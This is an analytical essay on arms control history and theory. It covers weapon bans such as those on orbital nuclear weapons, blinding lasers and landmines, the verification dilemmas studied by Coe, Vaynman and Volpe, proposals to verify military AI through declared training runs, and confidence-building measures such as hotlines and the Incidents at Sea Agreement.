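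The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited weapons of mass destruction in orbit and all weapons on the Moon. A bomb in orbit would have passed over its target only at certain times, and nobody could have repaired it. The United States and the Soviet Union already had hundreds of missiles that could reach the same targets within about half an hour. The Soviet Union tested a system that put a warhead into orbit and brought it down before it completed a full circuit, but the United States decided that this did not break the treaty.

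The 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit may soon face a harder test. In February 2024 the US government said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denied it, but in April vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. Armed forces now depend on thousands of satellites, so a nuclear weapon in orbit would be more useful to an attacker than it was in 1967.

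The Seabed Treaty of 1971 banned weapons of mass destruction from the sea floor more than 12 miles from the coast, before any country had such seabed weapons. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the Soviet Union had wanted to ban all military equipment there. The United States refused because it used sensors on the sea floor to track submarines, so the treaty allowed equipment already in use. Both countries could easily do without nuclear launchers on the seabed, since a submarine can carry the same missiles and is harder to find.

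The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 prohibits hostile changes to the environment with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". The United States had seeded clouds over Laos between 1967 and 1972 to wash out North Vietnamese supply routes with rain, but the results were doubtful. States gave up that technique, at least on a large scale, along with artificial earthquakes and steered hurricanes, which nobody knew how to produce. No government had a working environmental weapon in 1977. Scharre and Lamberth write that such weapons would undoubtedly have military value, which is probably true of any that worked.

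In most of these cases, states had other weapons that could do the job of the banned ones: missiles instead of bombs in orbit, submarines instead of launchers on the seabed, and dazzlers and ordinary rifles instead of blinding lasers. This suggests that the bans held because states gave up little by accepting them.

### What the lists of success factors say about timing

Scharre and Lamberth build on Watts's work and on a study by another legal scholar, Rebecca Crootof. Watts identified six factors that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate, and Crootof identified eight that affect whether a complete ban succeeds. In their own version, Scharre and Lamberth consider whether states want to restrain a weapon (desirability) and whether they could make the restraint work (feasibility). The table is based on their summaries of Watts's and Crootof's lists.

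| Factor | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Effective weapons resist regulation | Proven usefulness makes a ban harder | The most important part of desirability |
| Alternatives | Not listed | A ban is harder if nothing else can do the job | A unique capability adds to a weapon's value |
| Suffering | Wounds that army doctors can treat make regulation harder | Unnecessary suffering makes a ban likelier | Adds to desirability |
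| Danger to civilians | Not listed | Indiscriminate weapons are easier to ban | Adds to desirability |
| Disruption | Powerful states try to control disruptive weapons but rarely succeed | Not listed | Adds to desirability |
| Public opposition | Makes regulation easier | Can help but is far from decisive | Not a separate factor |
| Clarity | Not listed | A narrow, clear ban works better | Essential to feasibility |
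| Ability to comply and to check | Not listed | Not listed | Both add to feasibility |
| States involved | Not listed | How many join matters, and which ones | The fewer a rule needs, the better |
| Earlier rules | Not listed | Can help | Success builds on earlier success |
| Novelty | Mixed record | Not listed | Can help or hinder |
| Deployment | Widely deployed weapons resist regulation | Not listed | Makes a weapon harder to give up |

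Watts treats novelty and deployment as separate factors and sees a clear effect only from deployment. The distinction matters because a new weapon may already be in service. States tried to regulate bombing from the air while it was new, but they resisted regulating submarines. Scharre and Lamberth argue that timing works mainly by changing the other factors. States give up less if they agree to restraint early, but they may not yet know how horrible the weapon is. Nobody fully grasped the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until they had been used.

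Nearly every factor favoured a ban on blinding lasers. The weapons had limited uses, and armies had substitutes. Doctors could not repair the injuries, and campaigners had drawn attention to them. The rule was narrow, and earlier bans on exploding and expanding bullets gave states a precedent. The ban might therefore have succeeded even if negotiators had started ten years later, so its success cannot show how much timing contributed.

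### Bans on weapons already in wide use

Some states have given up weapons that their forces already relied on. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a missile that could hit targets throughout western Europe. The United States responded by stationing its own missiles there, starting in 1983. In 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

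Deployment may have helped produce the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The Soviet Union had refused to scrap its missiles in 1981, when the United States had none of the same kind in Europe to offer in exchange. But by 1987 it also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West. Both countries could still reach the same targets with bombers, submarines and longer-range missiles.

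The INF Treaty lasted about as long as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States formally accused Russia of violating it in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. Both governments had also complained that the treaty did not restrict China, which had built many missiles of the banned type.

Landmines were much more widespread than laser weapons. The CCW's original rules of 1980 let armies use mines if they marked the minefields or kept them away from civilians, and many armies ignored the rules. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. The conference that adopted the laser protocol in 1995 was also supposed to tighten the mine rules, but it completed only the work on lasers, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

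The same delegates considered both weapons in the same weeks and under the same consensus rule. They reached agreement on the weapon that few armies had, but not on landmines, which nearly all armies had. This fits the claim that deployment makes agreement harder. But landmines were also more useful to more countries, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of deployment from that of military value.

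Governments that wanted to go further left the CCW process. Canada invited them to negotiate a treaty that did not need everyone's consent, and in 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty. Unlike the laser protocol, it banned production and stockpiling as well as use. By 2022 states had destroyed or otherwise removed more than 53 million mines. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* describes decades of weaker agreements before the treaty and suggests that even the failed rules of 1980 helped lead to it.

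In 2008, 94 states signed a similar treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode. Scharre and Lamberth estimate that British and American cluster bombs left nearly 20,000 live submunitions after the Kosovo war. To win agreement, the drafters wrote a simple ban and put the exceptions into the definition. A weapon with fewer than ten submunitions does not count as a cluster munition if each is heavy enough, aims at a single target and can destroy or deactivate itself. Australia made sure the definition excluded its anti-tank shells. Such exceptions can make a late ban possible because they let states keep the versions they most want.

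Russia and the United States joined neither treaty. Russia has used both weapons in Ukraine, and the United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023. As of 2022, no member of the cluster munitions treaty had broken its ban on use, so the treaty did seem to restrain the states that joined.

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and by February 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had left the Mine Ban Treaty. Ukraine declared in 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty, which does not let a country at war withdraw until the war is over. The ICRC's *First Committee Working Paper 2025* (2025) warned of a "concerning retreat" by some states from their disarmament commitments.

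All six countries border Russia. They had considered mines dispensable when a land war in Europe seemed unlikely, but mines became valuable again after Russia's invasion. Finland had joined the Mine Ban Treaty only in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines, so a country can reverse its decision even after giving up its whole stock. Norway also borders Russia and stayed in, so the threat does not fully explain the withdrawals. The withdrawals do show that a ban can become a greater military disadvantage long after states have accepted it, and this is just as true of a ban agreed before deployment.

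### Comparing thirteen cases

The next table compares these agreements with the Hague rules, the submarine rules and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most of the outcomes follow Scharre and Lamberth's case summaries. The ratings of military value are rough judgements of how useful each weapon looked to the states that accepted limits on it.

| Agreement | Stage when states agreed | Apparent military value | Outcome |
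|---|---|---|---|
| Gas shells, 1899 | Early: nobody had a tested shell | Uncertain | Failed in the First World War |
| Bombing from the air, 1899 and 1907 | Early: before effective aircraft | Uncertain, then rising | Lapsed, then rejected by the main continental powers |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Late: in British service | Low for most armies | Held |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1930 and 1936 | Late: in wide use | High | Failed in the Second World War |
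| Military activity in Antarctica, 1959 | Early: no weapons stationed there | Low | Held |
| Weapons of mass destruction in orbit, 1967 | Early: not deployed | Low | Held so far |
| Nuclear weapons for states without them, 1968 | Early: not yet acquired | High | Mostly held |
| Weapons of mass destruction on the seabed, 1971 | Early: not deployed | Low | Held |
| Environmental modification, 1977 | Early: only cloud seeding tried | Low | Held |
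| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Late: in service | Moderate | Held for over 20 years, then collapsed |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Early: mostly prototypes | Fairly low | Mostly held |
| Landmines, 1997 | Late: in wide use | Moderate | Kept by most members, but some have left |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Late: in wide use | Moderate | Kept by members, ignored by others |

Early limits have a better record than late ones, but the difference could be due to chance. Six of the eight early limits have held or mostly held, compared with one of the five late ones if landmines and cluster munitions count as failures. There are 1,716 ways to choose which seven of the thirteen limits succeed, and 148 of them include at least six early ones, so if timing made no difference, a result at least this favourable to early limits would occur about 9% of the time.

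The result also depends heavily on what counts as success. Scharre and Lamberth describe the landmine and cluster munition treaties as generally successful in their summary table. If both treaties count as having held, three of the five late limits succeeded, and chance alone would favor early limits at least this strongly about 51% of the time.

Military value predicts the outcomes better than timing does. All six limits on weapons of low value have held. Of the other seven, only the limit on nuclear weapons for states that had none has held. If value made no difference, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Counting landmines and cluster munitions as successes raises that figure to about 5%, but the pattern is still much stronger than the one for timing.

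However, hindsight can bias the ratings of value. Gas might have received a lower rating if the First World War had ended in 1914, because Germany would not have needed it to break a stalemate. A successful ban may also keep a weapon's apparent value low by stopping armies from developing it. Blinding lasers might look more useful today if the United States had bought thousands of them in the 1990s and improved them in service. If the early ban prevented this, its timing contributed to the low value that seems to explain its success.

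Five of the six low-value weapons in the table were also early cases, so it provides little evidence about late bans on low-value weapons. The only example is the ban on expanding bullets, which held even though one major army was using them. This suggests that early agreement is not always necessary.

The best evidence that timing matters comes from nuclear weapons, because they are obviously valuable. In the 1960s many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have them within a few decades, but only nine do now. Nearly all the states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have not acquired them, while the five recognised nuclear powers still have theirs despite promising to pursue disarmament. South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up completely.

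This too has other explanations. The countries that built the bomb first were generally those that wanted it most and could best afford it. Many of the others lacked the money or materials, or relied on American protection. Inspections and export controls also made it harder for them to decide to build one later. But several countries without nuclear weapons, such as Germany and Japan, could have built them. They might have found it much harder to disarm once they had organised their defence around their own bomb.

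### Which cases are missing

Governments choose which weapons to discuss, so the cases are not the random sample that statistical tests require. Governments are also most likely to reach agreement on weapons they can easily do without, so any list of treaties will be full of low-value weapons. Project Ploughshares observes that preventive bans are rare and that most bans have followed visible harm. The few early bans may therefore have been unusually easy to agree on.

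Proposals that produced no ban leave fewer records. The table omits the talks on multiple warheads and anti-satellite weapons because they ended without one. It also omits every new weapon that no government proposed to limit. Including these cases would lower the success rates of both early and late arms control, but nobody has counted how many belong to each group.

The thirteen cases are also not independent, so they provide less information than thirteen unrelated cases would. The United States and the Soviet Union led the negotiations on several of them within about twenty years, and one agreement made the next easier. Scharre and Lamberth think the landmine treaty probably helped to produce the one on cluster munitions.

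The same war can count as both a success and a failure for arms control. Scharre and Lamberth's summary lists the Hague rule against poison as a success and the Hague declaration on gas shells as a failure, although many people would regard the First World War's gas attacks as breaches of both.

The INF Treaty shows that states can give up weapons already in service, and the gas declaration shows that early agreement does not guarantee restraint. But a sample like this cannot measure how much an early start improves a ban's chances of holding. To estimate that, researchers would need a list of new weapons compiled without regard to whether states tried to ban them, along with officials' ratings of each weapon's military value from the time.

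## Verification: detecting cheating without exposing secrets

Verification means finding out whether another state is keeping an agreement, by inspection, sensors or intelligence. Even states that intend to comply have often kept inspectors out. One explanation, from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), is that inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see where the country is weak, and the government that sent them can use this in a war or an arms race.

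### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, but must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more access than that limit allows, the two states cannot agree.

How much monitoring the first requirement calls for depends on how quickly a state could build the weapon in secret. Suppose that a secret effort costs *k* a year and has a probability *λ* of succeeding within the year, and that success is worth *G* more to the cheat than getting caught. The agreement gives the state a reward *S*. The state loses this reward if the effort succeeds, because the weapon then becomes obvious, or if monitors detect an unfinished effort, which they do with probability *τ*. Leaving aside the discounting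 of future gains, the state complies if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

With invented values of 0.4 for *k*, 10 for *G* and 2 for *S*, monitors need at least a 75% chance of detecting an effort that has a 20% chance of succeeding within the year. If the effort has a 10% chance of succeeding, a detection chance of about 22% is enough. If any inspection with more than a 60% chance of detecting cheating would reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, the two states could agree to limit the slower weapon but not the faster one.

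Some limits can be verified without inspectors. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so the naval powers of the 1920s could rely on spies and newspapers to detect violations. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain resisted because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, a shortage the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". If inspectors had exposed it, France would have doubted that Britain could keep its promise to defend France against Germany.

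In Iraq in the 1990s, the inspections needed to verify disarmament also threatened Saddam Hussein's own security. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to see his palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off between transparency and Saddam's security, there would have been no war in 2003. That is a strong claim, given that the American government had other reasons to want Saddam gone, but they do explain why he behaved as if he were guilty.

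Careful design can sometimes reduce how much verification exposes secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors for what became the INF Treaty go anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept this in its own factories. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. They also had a radiation detector that could distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. It did this by measuring neutrons, with little disruption to Soviet operations, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

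Coe and Vaynman also derive the surprising result that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always find an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. The history of multiple warheads makes this hard to accept, because Kissinger's scientific advisers thought the United States could monitor a ban without any inspections, and Nixon still did not want a ban. Better verification helps only governments that would accept the limit if they could check it.

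### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s seismometers could detect an underground nuclear test but could not always tell it from an earthquake, so someone had to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Technical experts at first thought such tremors might prompt as many as 100 inspection requests a year, according to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections after the United States suggested 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies".

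Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev returned to the idea in December 1962, apparently because of a misunderstanding. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had spoken informally twice with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history, reports that the Soviet side thought Dean had offered two to four inspections a year, while Dean insisted the figure was eight to ten. In February 1963 the United States came down to seven, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

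American negotiators wanted inspection teams to search 700 to 800 square kilometres around each tremor, from low-flying aircraft and on the ground, and to drill if necessary. A Soviet diplomat asked William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, for specific values linking the seismic data to the number of inspections. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records that Foster doubted an exact relationship existed and said that political judgments also played a part. He did explain that with three inspections a year, the United States would have to save one until late in the year, leaving only two for the preceding months.

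The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963) records that in February Foster expected 40 or 50 unidentified tremors a year in the Soviet Union and thought that other information might rule out as many as half. That would leave as few as 20 to 25. If one of 25 tremors were a secret test and inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 12% chance of visiting the right place with three inspections and a 28% chance with seven. If three of the 25 were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would rise to 33% with three inspections and 65% with seven. Inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors. But a government could not calculate how much risk to accept, and Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that three and seven inspections were both political judgments about that risk.

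On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of even two or three inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty therefore left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections. Fear of spying was probably not the only obstacle to a full ban. Foster had offered to accept restrictions near sensitive sites, and complained that the Soviets never responded to American proposals on how inspections would work.

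### Distinguishability and integration

Some technologies with both military and civilian uses are harder to inspect than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) separates two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how engineers develop it, where users deploy it and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely a technology is used across a military and the civilian economy. Low distinguishability means that outsiders need a closer look, and high integration means that a closer look exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

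| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Few obstacles, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Inspections would expose too much, but intelligence or limited access is often enough, as with warships |
| Military use hard to recognise | Inspections are necessary but tolerable, as with nuclear plants | Inspections are necessary but expose too much, as with cyber weapons |

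Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the dead zone. Nuclear technology falls outside the dead zone because it has so few uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants. They mentioned no wider military danger, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

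The study covers 24 technologies, five of which changed category over time, making 29 cases. Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 cases strongly support their predictions, including the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons, and that one, biotechnology, gives weaker support. They count the other five as neutral. The victors in a war imposed the limits on airships, railway guns and torpedoes, and states had other reasons not to want limits on early firearms and hypersonic vehicles.

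That record is less impressive than it looks. The study predicts "modest" prospects for arms control when a technology needs inspections and can tolerate them, and it counts both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the failure to freeze missile numbers in 1964 as strong support for that prediction. It also counts motor vehicles as strong support for the dead zone, although its summary lists no attempt to limit them. The scheme compares military uses only with civilian ones, but many agreements have to distinguish between two military uses, such as missiles with one warhead and missiles with several.

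### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe find in the dead zone. Its negotiators left out inspections because the Soviet Union would not have accepted them. The United States saw little military value in its own biological weapons and had already decided to give them up, so it assumed the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat.

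The Soviet government instead built the largest biological weapons programme in history and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, which officially developed medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American intelligence suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, described the programme to British intelligence after defecting in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

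Inspections might not have exposed it much sooner, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Iraq concealed most of its biological programme for years after the Gulf War, even with inspectors in the country. Coe and Vaynman report that the truth emerged only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

Talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in the early 2000s. By then, equipment that could be used to make such weapons had spread almost everywhere, and biotechnology companies strongly opposed letting inspectors near their research. Members exchange annual reports, but no inspectorate checks them.

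The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections, which Vaynman and Volpe's theory does not easily explain. They rate chemical and biological technology the same, with military uses that are hard to recognise, little use by armed forces and a great deal of use by civilian industry. In their online appendix, they explain that chemical companies were already heavily regulated and had fewer secrets that would help a competitor. This is plausible, but it comes from studying the negotiations afterwards, and the ratings alone would not have shown which convention could have inspectors.

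### Whether inspection is easier early

If a technology finds more uses as it spreads, inspecting it early should expose fewer unrelated secrets. The five technologies that changed category in Vaynman and Volpe's study allow a rough check of this argument, though Vaynman and Volpe do not make it themselves.

| Technology | Year of change | Recognising military use | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
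| Firearms | 1840 | Became easier | Rose in armed forces |
| Biotechnology | 1953 | Stayed hard | Rose in the civilian economy |
| Long-range rockets | 1970 | Became easier | Stayed low |
| Satellites and spacecraft | 1970 | Became harder | Rose in both |
| Drones | 2006 | Became harder | Rose in the civilian economy |

Integration rose in four of the five cases and fell in none. This supports the inference only weakly, because the ratings of the other 19 technologies never changed. Drones are the clearest recent example. Until 2006 armed forces owned nearly all drones, and an observer could recognise a large one by its range and support bases. Then American regulators issued the first commercial licence, companies began to build cheap drones for farming and construction, and many military models came to look like civilian ones.

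A technology that nobody has developed yet gives monitors little to look for. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, so the United States wanted extensive inspections to verify a missile freeze. The Soviet Union refused them. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while civilian rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres, so the United States could drop its demand for inspections. Coe and Vaynman instead credit better spy satellites, but on either account waiting made verification easier.

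The best time for an agreement may be when a weapon is visible but not yet proven. Multiple warheads were at this stage between 1968 and 1970, but biological weapons never were. The 1972 convention came a year before scientists developed the technique that made genetic engineering a business, so inspections would have cost companies less then than later. The Soviet Union still refused them, which suggests that a low commercial cost is not enough to secure inspections if a government wants to keep its military laboratories closed.

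### Military AI, application by application

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. They consider AI as a whole, but the obstacles vary between applications. The table below applies their two properties to three applications. Its entries are inferences, not results from their study.

| Application | What outsiders can see | What they cannot see | What inspections could expose |
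|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | The data centre and its power supply | What the model is for | Commercial methods and other government work on the same chips |
| Targeting software | Very little | Whether it exists and what it recommends | Intelligence sources, target lists and command networks |
| Autonomous vehicles | Large ships and aircraft, and some tests | Whether a person or a program picks the targets | Sensors, communications and weaknesses in combat |

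Targeting software is the clearest example of the dead zone, where inspectors can't tell military technology from civilian technology without learning military secrets. It can run on ordinary computers and resemble a commercial image-recognition program, and an inspector who examined it closely enough to tell the difference would learn how the army fights.

Governments could probably count large autonomous warships, much as they counted battleships in the 1920s. They would have far more trouble verifying that a person still chose each target after a software update. Small drones are even harder to monitor, since an army can buy them from a civilian factory.

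Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use such technologies instead of which ones they possess, as the Geneva Protocol did with gas. But a violation then becomes visible only after the damage is done. With autonomous weapons, it might not be visible even then, because the wreckage may not show who or what chose the target.

A rule on training could cover every large run, military or civilian, so that no one would need to determine a run's purpose. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar idea for the interwar years, a ban on making any mechanised vehicles, which would have been easier to verify but would have deprived the civilian economy of cars and lorries. Requiring companies to declare large training runs would harm the economy much less than a ban, since they could still carry them out.

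### Declared training runs

Daley describes such an arrangement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run that used more than an agreed amount of computation on specified chips, and an undeclared run above that amount would be a violation. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A joint technical body would compare these records with inventories of chips and could ask for access if the two did not match. Neither country would have to limit its AI, but each would have less reason to fear a surprise.

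This requires both countries to value the warning. A country that expects a small lead to become permanent would prefer to keep its progress secret, as Daley acknowledges.

Even records that omit the content of a training run could reveal a lot. Their timing might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps might show how often its chips fail. An intelligence service could combine them with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and shipments of parts to estimate when the next model will be ready or how much computing power the country could mobilise in a crisis. AI makes this analysis easier, so tools that help to find hidden training runs also help to spy on declared ones. A government also has to consider what a rival with better AI could learn from stored records years later.

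Daley expects the problem to reinforce itself. A government that fears spying will release less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then demand more access, which makes the first government fear spying more. They can also present any remaining way to cheat as proof that the agreement can't be verified, as opponents of the test ban did.

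Engineers hope to avoid this problem by building the monitoring into the hardware. A chip could use a secret key to sign a record of its own activity, which would make later changes to the record detectable. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof might then show that a run had stayed below the threshold without revealing anything about the model.

Detecting cheating without exposing secrets has so far worked only on a small scale. Daley reports that recent research measured and reduced information leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. The research did not test a complete monitoring system against a government determined to cheat or spy, and Daley calls it "conjecture" whether monitoring the largest computing clusters could keep secrets safe from such an opponent. Under stated assumptions, cryptography can limit what a particular record reveals, but it cannot stop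 an intelligence service from combining that record with other information.

Even reliable records would not detect every violation. A state could use undeclared chips or split one training run among several companies or countries. More efficient training methods could let a developer build a stronger model without reaching the threshold, and a model can gain abilities without a new training run if it uses more computation on each answer. The records would measure computation, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent of the neutron measurement that identified the SS-20, because methods for examining a model's inner workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

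Verification also needs to be fast, because monitors who discover a prohibited run only after the developer has finished and copied the model are too late to prevent it. Daley therefore wants checks during training and a quick procedure for challenging a suspicious run. Laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists could start testing such methods before governments agree on any limit. Seismologists did something similar for nuclear tests, working in an international group for two decades on methods later used in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI is changing too fast for testing to take that long.

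## How confidence-building measures work and how well they have worked

A government that refuses inspections may still agree to set up a hotline or announce military exercises, since neither reveals many secrets. Rivals have therefore often agreed on confidence-building measures (CBMs) when they could not agree on arms limits. Most military CBMs since the 1960s belong to four types, which guard against different mistakes.

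| Type | What rivals exchange | Mistake it guards against | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communication | Urgent messages | Misreading a sudden move | Nobody answers |
| Rules for encounters | Agreed signals and manoeuvres | Taking harassment for an attack | One side wants a confrontation |
| Advance notice and observation | Dates, places and sizes of exercises | Taking an exercise for an invasion | States use the exceptions or refuse to explain |
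| Exchange of information | Regular reports on forces, laboratories or doctrine | Imagining secret preparations | Many states don't report, or some lie |

### Hotlines and risk reduction centres

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The following June, their governments agreed to set up a direct link that cut the delay to minutes. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the link connected teleprinters in Moscow and the Pentagon and had no voice line. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. On a telephone, leaders would have depended on hurried interpreters and might have said something they had not thought through.

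In the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the American and Soviet governments used the hotline almost two dozen times. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft towards it and told Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders would not think the Americans were joining the war. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and President Johnson moved his fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The hotline made it less likely that the two leaders would misunderstand each other, but they could also use it to make threats.

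In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which exchange the routine notices that arms control agreements require. In November 2024 Russia used this channel to warn the United States about half an hour before it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile could carry nuclear warheads, and without a warning the launch might have looked like the start of a nuclear attack. Relations were terrible, but both centers routinely handled launch notices.

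A hotline is useless if the other side does not answer. North Korea stopped answering South Korea's calls in February 2016, after the South closed a jointly run industrial park, and did not resume until January 2018. It stopped again in 2023. South Korea and China opened lines between their navies and air forces in 2008, but the Arms Control Association reported that they had used them only a few times and never in a simulated crisis. By contrast, American and Soviet operators tested their link every day.

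The United States has had similar trouble with China. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing who would talk to him. The two defence ministries have had a dedicated telephone link since 2008. Yet when American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks. Better equipment would not have solved the problem, because the United States wanted to talk when relations were bad and China treated talks as something the Americans had to earn.

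### Rules for ships and aircraft that meet

In the 1960s the Soviet Union built a navy that could operate far from home, and Soviet and American crews began to harass each other. They bumped ships, flew low over decks and pointed weapons. In 1967 Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed while making passes over the aircraft carrier *Essex*, killing everyone on the plane. A captain might also mistake a mock attack for a real one and open fire.

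The United States proposed talks on incidents at sea in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The two navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It required crews to avoid collisions, stay out of each other's formations and use recognised international signals when manoeuvring nearby. According to Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, it also banned crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes. Nor could they shine searchlights at the bridges of the other side's ships or perform aerobatics over the other side's ships. Each side normally had to give three to five days' warning of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

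The agreement set no minimum distances. Soviet negotiators wanted them, but the Americans insisted on general rules of good seamanship, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article. The disagreement has continued since. In 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea. The article suggests that fixed distances would now make sense because radar and satellite navigation can measure them easily. Fixed distances would make violations easier to prove, but pilots would also know exactly how close they could come without breaking the rules.

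The procedure for following up on incidents mattered as much as the rules. A navy with a complaint passed it to the other country's naval attaché, and the two navies then discussed the year's incidents at an annual meeting. Both could bring photographs, charts and logs, so they could argue over evidence rather than each other's intentions. Chai (2003), in *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait*, writes that the side at fault usually admitted it and corrected the problem.

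This procedure survived very bad years in US-Soviet relations. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement eight times around the landing ship *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting, due in Moscow that May. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), a Pentagon lawyer argued against postponement because the meeting was where the United States could seek redress. The Americans went but skipped the lavish entertainment outside Moscow. Their hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

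A harder test came in September 1983, when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner and its navy then obstructed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The American Pacific Fleet commander recalls in Winkler (2016), *Trust Began with a Lie*, that he told the Soviets to "cut it out" if the agreement meant anything, and that they did. John Lehman, the navy secretary, said in 1983 that the US Navy had also changed its procedures after the Soviets complained about how American fighters approached Soviet bombers.

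The figures on incidents are often repeated but uncertain. Chai reports more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and only about 40 potentially dangerous ones between June 1982 and June 1983. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, also reports a fall from 100 to 40, but within two years of the agreement. Chai's date is probably right, since it comes from Lehman and newspaper reports of the time. But "serious" and "potentially dangerous" may not mean the same thing, and neither author says how often the two navies met. Incidents probably fell a great deal, but the exact size of the drop is unknown.

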